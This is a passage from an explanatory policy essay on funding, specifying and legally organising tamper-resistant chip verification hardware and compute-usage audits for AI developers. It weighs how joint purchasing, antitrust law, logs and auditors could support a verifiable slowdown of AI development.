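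Petrie and colleagues still think commercial demand could help at the start. In their sketch, developers' wish to protect their models combines with American export controls to produce early devices, perhaps a modified network card and some simple seals. Governments then require these devices in certain data centres, and countries later adapt them for an international agreement. The sketch relied partly on the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules from January 2025 that included security requirements for some foreign data centres. In May 2025, the US government announced that it would withdraw those rules, which weakened one of the two main reasons to build the devices.

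### Proposed incentives

Several groups have suggested ways for governments and donors to make up for the missing demand:

| Proposal | Who suggested it | Does it create a buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| A three-year public research programme of about $30 million | IFP | No |
| Easier exports for chips with specified security features | CNAS | Indirectly, by opening foreign markets |
| Tamper protection and attestation in security standards for data centres | Petrie and colleagues | Yes, among data centres that need the approval |
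| The same features as a condition of high-security government purchases | Petrie and colleagues | Yes, for the government's own chips |

IFP's programme would develop the technology into a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then finish the design and build it. The money could go through a DARPA-style programme with competing teams, or to a single non-profit created for the task. Either approach could solve the technical problems, but suppliers might still have no orders for the well-tested device.

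The export proposal would most resemble an advance market commitment if the government published its specification early and promised to approve any chip that met it. Foreign customers would provide the money, so the promise would cost the government little. The promise would be valuable only where export controls blocked sales that a supplier wanted to make, and a later administration might withdraw it.

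Government purchases would give suppliers real orders, but Petrie and colleagues would add the requirement only if it didn't significantly hamper procurement. This kind of exception weakened the Defense Department's Orange Book programme, because agencies bought unrated computers when rated ones were inconvenient. Petrie and colleagues also point out that purchasers often have no suitable standard to require, for example for tamper protection on AI chips.

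None of the proposals in the table commits a buyer to a stated number of devices at a stated price. Developers could make such a commitment themselves, and experience with vaccines and carbon removal suggests that suppliers could rely on a shared order more easily than on separate ones.

### What a joint order would have to specify

"Tamper-proof verification hardware" is too vague for a contract. An order would need to settle at least the following:

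- **The claim.** The buyers might want proof of how many operations went into each training run, within a stated margin of error.
- **The attacker.** Longview Philanthropy distinguishes owners who aren't trying to cheat, owners who would cheat only in secret, and states that would cheat openly. It thinks hardware is most useful against secret cheating, because a good chance of detection would deter it.
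- **The enclosure.** It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each B200 chip and still allow repairs.
- **The effect on the chip.** The order should limit the extra cost, the power use and the slowdown.
- **Control.** The buyers have to agree on who may inspect the design and whose signatures can change the rules.
- **The test.** An independent laboratory needs a list of attacks that the device must resist.
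- **The sale.** The supplier needs a quantity, a price, a delivery date and a minimum payment.

A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each chip, but somebody has to open it whenever a part inside fails. If each chip has a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, an enclosure around one chip has a 5% chance of being opened that year, one around eight chips has a 34% chance, and one around a rack of 72 has a 98% chance. The buyers could avoid many of these repairs by paying for spare chips inside the enclosure.

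The test would also take work. The American FIPS 140 standard rates the physical protection of small security devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with its highest rating, and none was an AI chip. They thought a state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, but they couldn't estimate the cost per device.

An order for 100,000 devices, one per chip, at $1,000 each would bring the supplier $100 million. If each device cost $400 to make, $60 million would remain for the design. That is well within Petrie and Aarne's range of $10–100 million for the design cost, but a supplier that feared the upper end would want a larger order or a grant. Five developers could place this order by covering 20,000 chips each, if none of them waited for the others to pay.

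### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint purchasing against the harm to competition, and a shared security specification has obvious benefits. Courts are much stricter with competitors that fix prices or agree to limit output.

A joint order could cause several problems. To work out the size of the order, developers might tell each other how many chips they planned to install and when, which would reveal a lot about their future products. If they all refused to buy chips without the device, a supplier that couldn't make it might accuse them of an illegal boycott. They might also use their combined buying power to force down the price of the chips themselves.

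An agreement to use the device to slow AI development would be even riskier. A customer could argue that the developers had conspired to withhold better products, and cite the signed certificates as evidence that they had carried out the agreement. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. In his essay, quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

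Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by keeping the joint purchase separate from any agreement to limit training, which would probably need a law to protect it. An independent body could collect each company's order quantity in confidence, publish the specification and place the order. Each developer would remain free to buy other chips and to decide how much to train. The group could also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge the plan, though this would not stop a private company from suing.

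### Whether logs and auditors would be enough

Developers may be able to prove what they need to without new hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to slow AI development by moving computing power from research that improves models to other uses, such as serving customers. Each company would do the following:

1. Record every job in a database, with its chip-hours, its user and the type of chip, and also the model or data where relevant.
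2. Convert the chip-hours into a common unit and sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't.
3. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. Let an outside auditor verify the results.

In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company uses 64% of its computing for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers. An agreement might require it to reduce the share used for that research. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where the law punishes false statements, such as in their financial reports, so that executives would have a personal reason to check them.

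Dean and Larsen think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They believe additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000, which is enough to train a large model.

Better hardware would reduce this error but not eliminate it. A guarantee processor could make it harder to falsify the number of operations, but it could not detect a job that the company ran on somebody else's unprotected chips. It would also have trouble distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, since the calculations can be much the same. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a search for flaws in computer systems, where the device cannot distinguish a user who plans to repair the flaws from one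 who plans to exploit them. A company would still need auditors to judge such cases.

The main disadvantage of auditors is that they see secrets. Petrie and Aarne note that detailed logs can reveal how a developer works and may take skilled engineers a long time to check. They suggest giving regulators the logs after a delay, when the information is less valuable, or keeping them on site unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A developer that accepts permanent outside evaluators, as Amodei proposes, has already accepted much of this exposure.

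For an agreement between American companies, logs and auditors therefore look cheaper than special hardware and could start years sooner. Longview Philanthropy likewise believes that inspectors can verify the conduct of typical private companies without special hardware, because they generally aren't looking for ways to break the rules. A slowdown would give companies a stronger motive to cheat, but courts, regulators and whistleblowers could still act against them.

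Rival governments have fewer alternatives. China would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by an American company, and neither China nor the United States would want the other's engineers reading its training logs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do, by tracking chips or changing their design. Yet Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods could make flexHEGs unnecessary here too, if the main governments trusted each other enough not to need such secure and private verification.
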